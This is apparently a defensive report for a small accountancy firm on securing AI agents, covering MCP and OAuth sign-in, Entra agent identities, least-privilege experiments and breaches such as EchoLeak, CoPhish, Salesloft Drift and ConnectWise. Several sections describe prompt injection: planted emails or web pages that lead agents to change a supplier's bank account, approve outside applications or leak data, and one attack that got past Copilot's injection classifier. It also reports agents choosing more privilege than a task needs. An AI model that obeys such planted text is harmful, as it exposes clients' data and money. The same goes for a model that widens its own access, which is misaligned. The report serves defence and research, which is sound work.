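The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to tools and data. The agent's application is the client and connects to an MCP server, a program that might offer tools such as "search mail" or "create invoice". Google's *Agent tools and security updates for Workspace developers* (2026) announced a gradual rollout of Google's own MCP server for Workspace from 1 May, and administrators can manage access to Workspace's APIs through the existing API controls.

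Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) contains the July rules for connecting to a server over the web:

1. The client contacts the server without a token. The server refuses and tells the client where to find the service that issues tokens.
2. The client opens a browser, and the user signs in and approves the request.
3. The client asks for a token and names the MCP server it wants to use.
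4. The server checks that the token is meant for it before carrying out the request.

The server must not accept tokens meant for other services or pass the client's token on to those services. This prevents a malicious server from using the agent's token to open the office manager's mailbox on another service.

The server may still need its own access to the mailbox. In October 2025, South noted that MCP had not fully standardised this sign-in and that developers often built their own solutions. If a server uses one administrator's account for everyone, a trainee's agent may be able to read anything that administrator can. The accountancy should ask a vendor which account its server uses.

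Authorisation is optional in MCP, so a server that supports the protocol may not require sign-in. MCP's authorisation rules for web connections don't apply to a server that runs on the user's own computer and communicates through standard input and output. Such a server should get its credentials from its environment, often as a stored API key. Desktop agents commonly use local servers, so the keys these servers use need the same care as passwords.

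An agent's permissions can also build up. If it lacks a scope for a new task, the server can specify which one to request. The Model Context Protocol recommends that the client request its earlier scopes again at the same time, so that it doesn't lose them. An agent that needed to change a file once may therefore keep that ability. The user has to approve the increase, but someone who sees these prompts every day may stop reading them.

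### Cross-app access through an identity provider

Each of these connections normally requires the employee's consent, which the firm's administrator may never see. Cross-app access moves the decision to the firm's identity provider. Okta, which sells identity services, uses the name for its own version. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a related extension, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which the MCP project describes as stable. *MCP Server Authentication in 2026* (Raj, 2026) dates the extension's release to 18 June.

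Suppose the accountancy wants its agent to use a bookkeeping service. The office manager signs in to the agent through the firm's identity provider. The agent requests from the provider a grant that names the bookkeeping service, and the provider checks whether the administrator has allowed that connection for her. If so, the agent exchanges the grant for a token from the bookkeeping service, and she doesn't see another consent prompt.

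The Agentic AI Foundation says the MCP extension makes the firm's identity provider "the authoritative decision-maker for MCP server access". The accountancy's IT provider could approve the bookkeeping connection once and refuse all others. When the manager leaves, the IT provider could centrally block new access grants, though a token the agent already holds may keep working until it expires.

The agent, the bookkeeping service and the identity provider all have to support the method, and one of a small firm's products may not. The identity provider controls only whether the connection may exist and which permissions the agent can request, so the bookkeeping service still has to enforce limits on individual client records.

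### What an Entra identity doesn't control

Microsoft's preview from November 2026 gives Entra identities to agents on other companies' platforms. Besides the platforms already mentioned, Microsoft lists Amazon AgentCore, Databricks, Snowflake, Oracle, SAP, ServiceNow and UiPath. An administrator connects a platform once, and Agent 365 adds that platform's agents to a common list without requiring changes to their code. For some platforms, the list also shows what users asked an agent to do, which tools it called and whether it succeeded.

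The connection itself can create a risk. As of June, Microsoft required a stored access key to connect Amazon's agents and a service account key to connect Google's. The Amazon permissions it requested included the ability to run and delete agents as well as list them. In November, Microsoft previewed a way to connect supported platforms without stored secrets. A firm that connected before then should check whether the old key still exists and delete it once nothing needs it.

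Agents on other platforms, such as Amazon Bedrock and n8n, can also use Entra ID to reach a firm's own services. Microsoft describes two ways to set this up. One uses a helper program that runs beside the agent, and the other uses federation, in which Entra ID accepts proof of identity from the other platform. When the agent requests a token this way, Entra ID can refuse the request.

An agent with an Entra identity still has separate permissions on its home platform. Microsoft says Agent 365 "doesn't enforce runtime behavior" for agents from outside partners. If the accountancy's agent runs in AWS, it may use an Entra token for SharePoint, an AWS role for S3 and an API key for the bookkeeping service. Disabling its Entra identity stops it from getting new SharePoint tokens, but it can still read S3 and open the bookkeeping service.

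| What the agent does | Where the firm can stop it |
|---|---|
| Reads SharePoint with an Entra token | Entra ID or SharePoint |
| Reads S3 with an AWS role | AWS |
| Uses a Google Cloud service account | Google Cloud |
| Reads Gmail with an employee's consent | Google Workspace |
| Calls a bookkeeping service with an API key | The bookkeeping service |
| Runs its model and instructions | The platform that hosts the agent |

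Agent 365 may let an administrator block or delete an agent on its home platform, but only if that platform's API supports the action. Deleting the agent may also leave its role or key behind. The accountancy's IT provider should keep a short list of every credential the agent uses and where to cancel each one, because the Entra admin centre may show only one of them.

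## Theory and controlled experiments on limiting agents

Even if a firm sets every control described so far correctly, an agent can still follow an instruction from someone who had no right to give it. Computer scientists call this the confused deputy problem.

### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described the problem in 1988 using the example of a compiler, a program that turns source code into something a computer can run. As *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells it, the compiler could write to a protected directory because it kept usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, so a user with no right to change the billing file in that directory could make the compiler overwrite it by choosing that file.

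According to Hossen (2026) in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, the flaw arises because one party gives the deputy its authority, another names the target, and nobody checks that the authority and the target belong together. At the accountancy, the firm gives the agent access to the invoice site, and a stranger's email can name the client file to open. A planted instruction doesn't change the agent's identity or permissions, so SharePoint handles the request the same way whether it began with the office manager or with the stranger.

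Permissions can limit the damage from planted instructions, because an attacker who uses them to control an agent can reach only what the agent can reach. But permissions provide no way to distinguish a legitimate instruction from a planted one.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) uses a narrower definition, in which the agent has rights that its own user lacks. For example, an employee asks for everyone's salaries, and the agent looks them up with its own access. Delegated permissions in Microsoft 365 largely prevent this version, but they don't help against the planted email, because the office manager is allowed to open the file that the stranger wants.

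Better models may make such attacks rarer but have not ended them. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) cites a test of 13 leading models in which 272,000 attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model. If emails to the accountancy succeeded at the lowest of those rates, an attacker would need to send about 200 for one to work, which would cost almost nothing.

### Separating reading from acting

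The main reply to this argument is that a planted instruction usually needs several abilities to do serious harm. Meta's "Rule of Two" says an agent should have at most two of these three:

- It reads text from untrusted sources.
- It can reach private data.
- It can change something or send information out.

The accountancy firm's agent reads emails from strangers and opens client documents, so it shouldn't be able to send mail. Even without that ability, it strictly breaks the rule because it can save drafts and delete messages.

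Dividing the work among several agents can help, but only if the planted text can't travel between them. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built five agents to pay a small firm's suppliers. One read email, one checked invoices, one approved payments, one made them, and a coordinator managed the list of payees. Considered separately, each agent followed the Rule of Two.

Alhindi then sent the team a genuine invoice with a planted request to change the supplier's bank account. The other agents passed the request to the coordinator in 23 of 40 runs, and in 7 the coordinator changed the account. No money went to the attacker during the test, but the next payment to that supplier would have gone to the new account.

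In another 40 runs, Alhindi replaced the email agent with a simple program that contained no language model and extracted only the invoice number, order number, total and supplier. The planted request reached no agent. This is strong evidence for the design, although the tests covered only one email and one older model, gpt-4o-mini. The accountancy can't copy the design completely, because its agent has to read a client's question to answer it.

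Human approval can also break up a harmful combination if the person looks closely. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) cites one company's report that users of its programming agent approved 93% of permission requests. The figure suggests that prompts rarely stop anything, but it doesn't show how many mistakes people made, because most of the requests may have been reasonable. Checking a finished draft is a better safeguard than approving "access to files", because the employee sees the bank details that the client would receive.

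### Why OAuth fits agents poorly

OAuth's consent step is designed for a person to read the prompt and press the button, but a browser agent in that person's signed-in session can press it instead.

In June 2026, Hossen tested whether text planted on a page could make agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 take unauthorised actions. The user asked the agent to summarise a page or help with setup work. The planted text led the agent to approve an outside application's access or register an outside address to receive the account's billing events. Without a defence, the agent completed the unauthorised action in all 73 runs. When harmless text replaced the planted text, no agent attempted the action in 92 runs.

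The planted text was direct and easy to see, and less obvious wording worked less often in a smaller test. Warning the model was an unreliable defence. When Hossen told Claude Haiku 4.5 that only the user's task could authorise access, 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. On another version of the pages, with labels that made the untrusted text easier to recognise, 1 of 10 succeeded.

A check by the service worked much better. Before the agent started, the service received a record of the application and account, or the outside address, named in the user's task. It rejected the unauthorised request in all 70 attack runs and allowed the action in all 73 runs where the user had asked for it. But in 49 of the 53 blocked attempts to approve an application, the agent's final answer advised the user to approve it herself.

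Hossen built the test site to receive this record, but an ordinary service may not be able to. A simpler precaution for the accountancy is to turn off user consent, so that neither the office manager nor an agent in her session can approve an application. The IT provider should never run a browser agent while signed in as an administrator, because the agent could then approve applications.

OAuth permissions are also too general for many tasks. *Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who wants an agent to send $100 to Bob. The bank can ask only whether the agent may make transfers, so the user has to authorise transfers of other amounts and to other people too. A newer OAuth extension can specify the amount and recipient, but then the user may have to approve every step.

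OAuth also works poorly when agents pass work to other agents. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) conclude in *AI Identity* that OAuth handles one step of delegation well but not a chain. An extension called token exchange can record who is acting for whom, as Muruaga notes, but it doesn't automatically reduce permissions at each step.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) shows how an agent can trigger a payment that the user never asked for. A user asks an agent to summarise invoices, and one of the emails contains a request for a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user wanted only a summary. The finance agent has a valid credential, so the payment service accepts the request.

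### Authorising a task instead of a type of action

Sharma and colleagues, who include a Microsoft researcher, propose a system called PAuth, in which the user's task itself serves as the authorisation. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of her Citi balance from her Chase account:

1. Chase receives the task and uses a language model to translate it into the request it should expect, a transfer to her Citi account of the Citi balance divided by four.
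2. Citi gives the agent the balance in a signed "envelope", which records where the number came from. The agent can't alter it without breaking the signature.
3. The agent sends Chase its payment request together with the envelope.
4. Chase compares the request with the one it expected. If the balance is $400, it accepts a payment of $100. For $101, or for a different recipient, it asks the user first.

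In tests across five simulated services, PAuth authorised all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 altered requests. The altered requests changed the amount or recipient, used the wrong tool or skipped a required condition. However, the tasks were clear, and the researchers assumed that users would review them carefully.

At the accountancy, such a system could in principle link each client's emails to that client's documents. While the agent handled one client's email, SharePoint would then block requests for other clients' files, even though the agent's ordinary permissions allow them. But "deal with the morning's invoice queries" is a much vaguer task than the payment example, and both the mail and file services would have to support the method.

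### Limits that follow the agent's session

Muruaga proposes a gateway outside the model that remembers what an agent has already done. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (*R*), the types of action it may take (*A*), the classes of data it may handle (*D*) and the combinations of actions it may not perform (*X*). When one agent delegates work to another, the gateway combines their scopes:

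*S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)*

The second agent can use only the resources, actions and data that both scopes allow, and it must obey every prohibition in either scope. If the accountancy prohibited sending external email after reading a client document, an agent that had read one could no longer send external email, even if it had permission for both actions.

This addresses a weakness of ordinary permissions, which treat each request separately, but it depends on a complete list of prohibited combinations. In one benchmark, the full list stopped every data theft, but removing a single pair let 39.9% of the attacks through. The gateway also loses its record of earlier actions when a new session starts, so an attacker could spread the theft over two sessions.

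Parkinson and colleagues propose a system in which an agent starts with few permissions and borrows more for a limited time, drawing on a budget that refills. Borrowing uses more of the budget as the agent approaches a prohibited combination of abilities. The amount is multiplied by 1/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of the combination the agent already has. Under the Rule of Two, the factor is 1.5 for an agent with one of the three abilities and 3 for an agent with two, but the system refuses the third ability outright. An ability counts until the session ends, because the agent may remember what it read. The researchers have not yet tested whether their system works. It resembles Microsoft's announced Dynamic Permissions.

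### What limits cost in practice

Several experiments have tested whether tighter limits stop attacks and whether agents can still do their work. They use AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an agent tasks in a simulated workplace or bank and plants instructions in the data it reads.

Alhindi compared agents that could call every function with agents that could call only the functions their task required. Muruaga's test of the session gateway included email, calendars and files.

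Two other papers report results for a tool filter, which uses a language model to choose the tools an agent will need before the agent starts. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculated results from earlier runs with GPT-4o, and *The Same Zero* (2026) ran the filter with DeepSeek-chat.

| Experiment | Tasks and sample | Successful attacks | Tasks completed |
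|---|---|---|---|
| Alhindi, gpt-4o-mini | Banking and Slack; 249 attack cases and 37 ordinary tasks, each run three times | 48% with all functions, 7% with only those needed | 68% with all functions, 58% with only those needed |
| Muruaga, Claude Sonnet 4.6 for task completion and Claude Haiku 4.5 for attacks | Email, calendar and files; 560 pairs of tasks and attacks for completion, 240 for attacks | Data theft: 90% without the gateway, 0% with it | 96.2% without the gateway, 81.5% with it |
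| Tool filter, GPT-4o | 76 tasks | 6.5% with the filter | 67.1% without the filter, 69.7% with it |
| Tool filter, DeepSeek-chat | Banking; 576 runs for each defence | 4.3% without the filter, 0% with it | 86.6% without the filter, 25% with it |

Alhindi's result is good evidence that removing unnecessary functions helps. The misled agents tried 2,095 times to call functions they didn't have, and the system refused every call. This control has the limit that the confused deputy argument predicts, because all the attacks that still succeeded used functions the task needed. About half of those attacks sent money to the attacker with the function the agent needed to pay a bill.

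The fall in completed tasks from 68% to 58% was not statistically significant, but with only 37 tasks, the experiment could easily have missed a real decline. It also gave each agent the functions used in the benchmark's own solution, whereas a firm has to choose permissions before it knows exactly what the agent will need to do.

Muruaga's gateway more clearly reduced task completion, by about 15 percentage points when it refused every action that needed approval and by about 10 points when the test simulated a person approving those actions. In the separate attack test, the gateway reduced successful deletions from 48.8% to 5%. It was weaker against unwanted calendar entries, which fell from 97.5% to 30%, because creating an entry often looked like part of the task.

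Those attack rates are much higher than a firm should expect from ordinary malicious emails, because Muruaga inserted the harmful action directly, as if the attacker already controlled the model. The aim was to test the gateway rather than the model's resistance.

The tool filter did not reduce the number of tasks GPT-4o completed, but it made DeepSeek-chat fail at most of them. *The Same Zero* attributes this difference to the filter's reliance on the model to follow its instructions. A firm should therefore test a restriction on its own tasks with its own model, since a low attack rate may mean only that the agent is completing few tasks.

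*The Same Zero* also tested a defence that refused transfers to accounts outside an approved list. It allowed 0.5% of attacks, and the agent completed 79.7% of tasks, a better balance than the filter achieved with the same model. A similar rule for email would have to check every recipient field. The tested version looked for fields such as "recipient" and "to", but the benchmark's email tool also used "recipients", "cc" and "bcc".

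Some defences try to solve the confused deputy problem more directly by tracking where information came from. For example, they may block a payment that uses a bank account from an untrusted email. In *SPA* (2026), this removed the last four successful attacks in 949 runs but reduced the share of tasks completed from 53% to 29%. That is a poor trade-off for an agent whose job is to use information from clients' emails.

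### How closely the tests resemble an office

Muruaga's email, calendar and file tasks most closely resemble work in Microsoft 365 or Google Workspace. Alhindi's banking and chat tasks resemble it less, though a payment sent to the wrong account is a realistic danger for an accounting firm. None of these tests used a live business tenant with years of forgotten sharing links, and no employee checked the agents' drafts.

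The experiments also mostly test limits on what an agent can do, such as sending a message or deleting a file, while the accountancy's narrow grant mostly limits whose data the agent can reach. They support the general principle of limiting agents, but they don't measure how much that restriction would help.

Choosing the smallest suitable permission can be difficult too. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, found that about 30% of the tasks generated from Microsoft Graph's published permission tables had no single smallest grant. For one task, an administrator could choose between a permission that reached 355 Graph endpoints (the addresses through which software makes requests) and one that reached 11. Each allowed something the other didn't, and Microsoft gave both the same privilege level.

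An agent shouldn't choose its own permissions without oversight. In *FORTIS* (2026), leading models chose tools with more privilege than necessary in roughly 37% to 66% of email tasks. The models in Xu's study did much better when they could choose from a prepared list of permissions, but in 22.1% of decisions they picked one when another option was at least as safe on every measure of risk.

### Microsoft's study of administrators

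AI can also help the person who sets the limits. Microsoft's Conditional Access Optimization Agent looks for gaps and overlaps in a firm's policies. Bono, Cheng and Lozano (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Conditional Access Optimization Agent*, reported that administrators who used it were 43% faster and 48% more accurate.

The researchers recruited 162 freelancers with identity management experience through Upwork and randomly gave 79 of them access to the assistant's suggestions. Everyone did the same four tasks in a simulated Entra tenant modelled on a small organisation. Both groups could search the web and use other AI tools, so the comparison measures what this assistant added to the help administrators could already get.

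| Task | Average score without the assistant | Average score with it |
|---|---|---|
| Find two policies to merge | 0.44 | 0.60 |
| Find missing baseline policies | 0.15 | 0.46 |
| Plan a gradual rollout | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| Add new users to existing policies | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| Total, out of 4 | 1.80 | 2.66 |

The 48% is the increase in total score. The assisted group still lost about a third of the available points, and its score for finding missing policies tripled but remained low. An IT provider who accepted the suggestions without checking them could leave important gaps.

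In the study, the tasks took about 62 minutes without the assistant and 40 with it, a difference of 35%. The 43% figure is based on an estimate of how long the unassisted group would have needed to match the assisted group's accuracy.

Random assignment makes this study better evidence than a customer testimonial, but Microsoft had an interest in the result. Its employees ran the study and tested the product on the four tasks it was designed to perform. Microsoft then used the figures to promote Entra at its Ignite conference, where it called the improvement in finding missing policies "incredible".

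The participants could only read the simulated tenant's settings, so the study didn't measure what happens when an administrator turns on a bad policy. It also didn't test whether people come to rely too much on the assistant over time. The accountancy's IT provider could reasonably use the assistant to find problems, then test each proposed policy in report-only mode before turning it on.

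## Reported flaws and breaches

Prompt injection has also worked against Microsoft 365 Copilot, which many small firms use. Researchers found that one email to an employee could make it give up confidential data. In most of the large breaches of 2025 and 2026, attackers stole or found the tokens and secrets that outside software used to reach its customers' data, then signed in as that software, without needing to mislead a model.

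### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

In January 2025 the research team Aim Labs told Microsoft about a Copilot flaw that the team called EchoLeak. Microsoft completed its fix in May, and Aim Labs published its findings on 11 June, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*.

EchoLeak was a "zero-click" flaw, meaning that the user didn't have to open an attachment or follow a link. When a user asks Copilot a question, it searches their mail and files for relevant text, and it could retrieve an attacker's email along with genuine documents. Instructions in that email could then make Copilot send out the confidential material it had retrieved.

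Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about AI security, called EchoLeak an extended version of an attack already seen in a dozen products. In the usual version, planted text makes an AI system copy private data into the address of a web link, and the data reaches the attacker's server when someone clicks the link. Willison argues that any system is open to such theft if it has access to private data, reads text from strangers and can send data out. Meta's Rule of Two warns against nearly the same combination.

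Copilot already used a classifier meant to recognise planted instructions and removed some links from its answers. *EchoLeak*, by Reddy and Gujral, describes how an attack got past both defences by chaining several bypasses.

The flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reported that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it and customers didn't need to do anything. Not having to act suits a firm without security staff, but it also means that customers could not have fixed the flaw themselves in the months before May.

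Businesses could only have reduced what Copilot could find. If the accountancy had removed the forgotten all-staff access to its payroll site, a malicious email to a trainee could not have exposed salaries through the trainee's Copilot. Conditional Access would not have helped, because the trainee had signed in properly. Copilot's audit records might have shown which files it opened, but the field that marks a detected prompt injection could have been empty because the classifier had missed the attack.

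EchoLeak also matters for the invoice agent, which can save drafts but not send them. When an employee opens a draft that loads an image from an outside address, the draft can send data to that address. The firm should have the agent write its drafts in plain text, without images or links.

### CoPhish and Copilot Studio

Datadog Security Labs' *CoPhish* (20 October 2025) described how an attacker could use a Copilot Studio agent to trick someone into approving a malicious application. The agent's page has a genuine Microsoft address and looks much like Microsoft's own Copilot. Its "Login" button leads to a consent prompt for the attacker's application. If the visitor accepts, the agent receives a token with their permissions and can pass it to the attacker.

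The usual advice to check a website's address doesn't help here. The visitor's web traffic wouldn't show the theft either, because the token travels from Microsoft's servers to the attacker's.

Datadog found that ordinary employees were at risk mainly from applications registered inside their own tenant, so an attacker first needed access to someone's account there. Employees could then approve the application's access to mail, Teams chats, calendars and OneNote notebooks. Application Administrators were easier to target from outside because they can approve any delegated permission for any application, including one in the attacker's tenant.

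The IT provider is therefore the most valuable target at the accountancy, and the firm's consent policy does not protect it. The provider should use a separate account for approvals and never follow a consent link from an email or chat while signed in to that account.

TechRadar's *Experts warn Microsoft Copilot Studio agents are being hijacked* reports that Microsoft described CoPhish as social engineering (an attack that works by deceiving a person) but acknowledged the problem. Datadog had listed gaps for ordinary employees and expected the consent changes Microsoft had announced for late October to close all of them except OneNote. That was too optimistic, since Microsoft's list in 2026 still left out Mail.Send.

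Datadog published a demonstration of CoPhish with a test user, and its post reports no victims. SC Media's *Microsoft Copilot Studio agents exploited in new phishing campaign* made CoPhish sound like an active series of attacks.

Turning off user consent would stop the attack on ordinary employees. Entra ID also lets employees register applications by default, and the firm should turn that off too. TechRadar lists multifactor authentication among the remedies, but it would add little protection, because the victim signs in herself and would complete the extra step.

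Datadog recommends watching the logs for "Consent to application" events and for changes to the part of a Copilot Studio agent that handles sign-in, which can reveal the attack afterwards. A firm would see the agent changes only if the agent was in its own tenant. Even then, they may be missing from the logs, because Knowles later found that Microsoft had again stopped consistently logging two of the four event types affected by the earlier audit gap.

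### Confidential email in Copilot, with no attacker

AI assistants can also bypass a firm's security controls without an attack. In early 2026, Microsoft 365 Copilot Chat summarised emails that firms had labelled confidential, even though they had configured it not to use them. Petri's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Exposes Confidential Emails Despite DLP Safeguards* attributes this to a code error that affected messages in users' Sent Items and Drafts folders.

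TechRadar's *Microsoft admits an Office bug exposed confidential user emails to Copilot* says the bug was discovered on 21 January. The bug did not affect inboxes, but sent replies often quote the messages they answer, so Copilot could presumably read incoming mail that way. Microsoft has since deployed a fix.

Underhill (2026) points out in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Bug Circumvented DLP Controls* that affected firms had set up both sensitivity labels and data loss prevention policies. Data loss prevention policies stop software or people from using or sharing certain information.

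Microsoft said that nobody saw anything they weren't already authorised to see. Intelligibberish's *Microsoft Copilot Was Reading 'Confidential' Emails for a Month* (2026) argued that this misses the point. Microsoft's statement matters because it means the bug did not open one employee's mailbox to another. But firms use these policies to control what happens to information after an authorised person has opened it.

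Suppose a partner at the accountancy drafts a confidential email about selling the firm, then asks Copilot to summarise her week so that she can update the staff. Copilot includes the sale, and she pastes the summary into a message without reading it closely. The staff learn about the sale even though every permission worked correctly. The bug shows that a safeguard failed, but this is weaker evidence than a known loss to a client or employee.

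Narrower permissions would have helped little here, because Copilot was reading the user's own mail. The accountancy could use a mailbox or account without Copilot for its most sensitive work, so that confidentiality does not depend on a label alone.

Copilot's audit records can include the labels on the emails it opened, so a firm could have used them to check whether the bug affected it. Under Purview's standard retention, any records from before mid-February 2026 had expired by mid-August.

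### Flaws in Entra Agent ID

Entra Agent ID, the system behind agent identities, has had at least one serious flaw. Silverfort's *Agent ID Administrator scope overreach* describes a mistake in the administrator role that Microsoft created for managing agents. Someone with this role was supposed to control only agent identities and related accounts, but could also take ownership of an ordinary service principal, add a credential to it and sign in as that application.

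Silverfort, which sells identity security products, believes the cause was how Microsoft built agent identities. Because agent identities are also service principals, the permission to change an agent's owner seems to have worked on ordinary service principals too. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user took over a service principal that held the Global Administrator role. In a small firm, an attacker might target a backup product that can read every mailbox.

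| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Silverfort identified the flaw |
| 1 March | Silverfort reported it to Microsoft |
| 26 March | Microsoft confirmed it |
| 4 April | The attack no longer worked in Silverfort's tests |
| 9 April | Microsoft confirmed that the fix had reached all customers |

The Hacker News (2026) similarly reported that the flaw could let someone take over identities unrelated to agents. Probably few firms were exposed, because the attack required the Agent ID Administrator role and Silverfort saw little use of it among its customers. But about 99% of those customers' tenants had at least one privileged service principal worth taking over. More than half used agent identities, and almost half of that group had over 100.

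An accountancy firm with one invoice agent has no reason to give anyone this role. But it could easily have assigned the role carelessly, because the Entra admin centre did not mark it as privileged, although Microsoft's documentation did.

Silverfort recommends alerts for new owners and new credentials on service principals, and the accountancy's IT provider should set up both. The attacker in Silverfort's demonstration added a secret to the service principal itself, so an alert that covers only application credentials could have missed it.

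Another risk follows from how blueprints work, so Microsoft cannot fix it in the same way. Datadog Security Labs showed that an attacker who adds a credential to a compromised blueprint can sign in as any agent made from it, in any tenant. If a vendor sells an invoice agent to 500 firms from one blueprint, a break-in at the vendor could expose all 500.

A customer can disable the vendor's agent in its own tenant but cannot replace the vendor's secret. The customer therefore depends on the vendor's security, unless Microsoft holds the blueprint, as it does for Copilot Studio agents. The narrower the agent's permissions, the less the customer could lose if the vendor's security fails.

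### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

Drift is an AI chat agent that handles sales enquiries on company websites. Its maker, Salesloft, let customers connect it to Salesforce, where many companies keep records of customers, sales and support requests. Drift held an OAuth token for each customer to make those connections work.

In August 2025 attackers stole the tokens of organisations linked to Salesloft's Drift. Larsen, Lin and colleagues at Google (2025) report in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* that the thefts from Salesforce ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. Google tracks the attackers as UNC6395. A Google analyst explained in CyberScoop's *Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree* that one token stolen from Salesloft gave access to the tokens of every organisation linked to Drift.

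The attackers used a customer's token to query Salesforce as if they were Drift. They counted the records, exported large amounts of data, then searched it for passwords, AWS access keys and tokens for Snowflake, a data storage service. People often paste such secrets into support requests, so one stolen token can give attackers access to several other systems.

Google knew of more than 700 organisations that the attackers might have affected, while Salesforce referred to "a small number of customers". These statements don't necessarily conflict, because Google was counting potential victims rather than confirmed thefts, and Salesforce has a very large customer base.

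The attackers also had tokens for Drift Email, which connected to customers' mail, and on 9 August they used them to open a very small number of Google Workspace mailboxes. Larsen and colleagues state that the attackers could not have reached any other account in the same organisation, because only those mailboxes had been connected to Drift. This is some of the clearest evidence from a real breach that narrow access limits damage. If Drift had been given domain-wide delegation for Gmail, one stolen credential could have opened every mailbox in the organisation.

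The attackers did not need the chat agent's model to misunderstand an instruction or take a harmful action, so better resistance to prompt injection would have made no difference.

Consent limits would probably not have prevented the theft either, because Drift was a genuine product that companies had deliberately connected, and a careful administrator might well have approved it. But that administrator could have asked which Salesforce records a sales chat agent needed. The agent may have had little use for some of them, such as old support requests.

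On 20 August Salesloft and Salesforce revoked Drift's tokens, which stopped the attacks. Salesloft initially said the theft affected only customers who had connected Drift to Salesforce. After finding the mailbox thefts, Google advised all Drift customers on 28 August to treat every token stored in Drift as potentially compromised. If one of the accountancy's vendors reports a breach, the firm should revoke all of that vendor's access without waiting to learn which connections the attackers used.

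The attackers deleted the jobs that had run their queries, but Salesforce's logs remained. A customer that knew to check those logs could still find out what Drift's account had searched for.

### Vercel, April 2026

Vercel, a company that hosts websites and applications, suffered a breach through an AI product that one of its employees had connected to a work account. Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026) gives this sequence:

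1. In about February 2026, an employee of Context.ai, a small AI company, picked up malware that steals passwords and tokens. The employee had reportedly downloaded cheating scripts for the game Roblox.
2. In March, the attackers used what they had stolen to enter Context.ai's AWS systems. They copied OAuth tokens belonging to users of its AI Office Suite, including one for a Vercel employee's Google Workspace account.
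3. They used that token to get into the employee's Google account.
4. From there, they reached Vercel's internal systems and began to read the settings of customers' projects.
5. On 19 April, Vercel disclosed the breach.

Older summaries may give a different timeline because Trend Micro first dated the initial break-in to June 2024 and thought the attackers had been active for 22 months. On 21 April, after Context.ai published its own account, Trend Micro corrected this to about two months.

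The project settings often contained database passwords and API keys. Vercel restricted access to settings marked as sensitive, but customers had to mark each one themselves. The attackers could read unmarked settings in the limited group of projects they reached. A Context.ai employee's infected computer helped expose the keys stored there.

One customer reported that OpenAI warned them on 10 April that a key had leaked, nine days before Vercel's announcement. The customer said the key had never existed outside Vercel. This single report doesn't prove that Vercel knew of the breach by then, but the accountancy's IT provider should take such warnings seriously because they may arrive before the vendor's own notice.

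Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, said he strongly suspected that AI had helped the attackers work faster, because they moved quickly and knew Vercel's systems well. Trend Micro treats this as an interpretation, since ordinary scripts can also be fast.

The employee's password and sign-in checks did not protect the account, because the stolen token worked without a new sign-in. Requiring an administrator to approve outside apps might have prevented the breach, or at least led someone to ask whether the AI Office Suite needed access to company data. A small firm that has kept Google's default settings does not require this approval.

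A narrower grant would probably have limited the damage, but it's hard to say how much because Vercel has not explained exactly how the attackers moved from the employee's Google account to its internal systems. They might have found a password in an email, used a document or gone through another connected service.

The breach could easily have started at a much smaller company. A trainee at the accountancy might try a free AI tool with her work account and soon forget about it. The tool's maker would then hold a token that gives access to her mail or files, and the accountancy would depend on the security of every computer that can reach that token.

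Trend Micro says Google keeps records of outside apps' access for six months on many plans, so Vercel's two-month breach should have fallen within that period.

### ConnectWise, October 2026

The ConnectWise breach is the closest published case to the accountancy, although the compromised product was not an AI agent. ConnectWise sells software to managed service providers, which run IT for smaller firms. Its Cloud Backup product, formerly SkyKick, copies customers' Microsoft 365 data so they can restore it later.

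Attackers obtained the credential that Cloud Backup used to sign in to its customers' tenants. By the evening of 16 October, the security company Huntress had confirmed unauthorised sign-ins at 162 tenants, according to IntelFusions' *Stolen ConnectWise backup credential opens 162 M365 tenants* (2026). Anyone with the credential could use the product's permissions to read mail, files and Teams data, and to write data back, in every tenant that had approved the product.

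On 13 and 14 October, the attackers had also tried to guess passwords at four law firms. Their attempts locked two accounts but, as far as Huntress could tell, they got into none. The next day, they used the backup product's credential to move from one tenant to another every few seconds. Multifactor authentication could not stop them, because no person was signing in.

Conditional Access would not have helped either. As of 2025, its policies for ordinary service principals covered only applications registered in the firm's own tenant, so they did not cover an outside vendor's product like this one.

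Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributed the breach to Storm-0940, a group aligned with the Chinese state. The group used ARTEX, an AI-powered security-testing framework that attackers have adopted for real break-ins. Burke's *China State-Aligned Group Storm-0940 Used Agentic AI* (2026) reported Microsoft's figure of 2,900 sign-in attempts a minute.

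Published victim counts differ because they measure different things. EconoTimes' *Microsoft Links ConnectWise Cloud Backup Compromise to AI-Assisted Attacks* (2026) gives Microsoft's figure of more than 2,250 tenants where the group tried to sign in. In November, Security Buzz's *One Stolen ConnectWise Credential Reached Nearly 1,000 Microsoft 365 Tenants* (2026) reported that the credential had reached nearly 1,000 tenants, about six times Huntress's early count.

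Palmer (2026), in *ConnectWise Shuts Off Cloud Services*, reported on 19 October that ConnectWise had taken Cloud Backup and two other services offline while it investigated. Two days later, the company said restoring them would take several days. A firm with no other backup had to manage without one during that time, even if the attackers had never entered its tenant.

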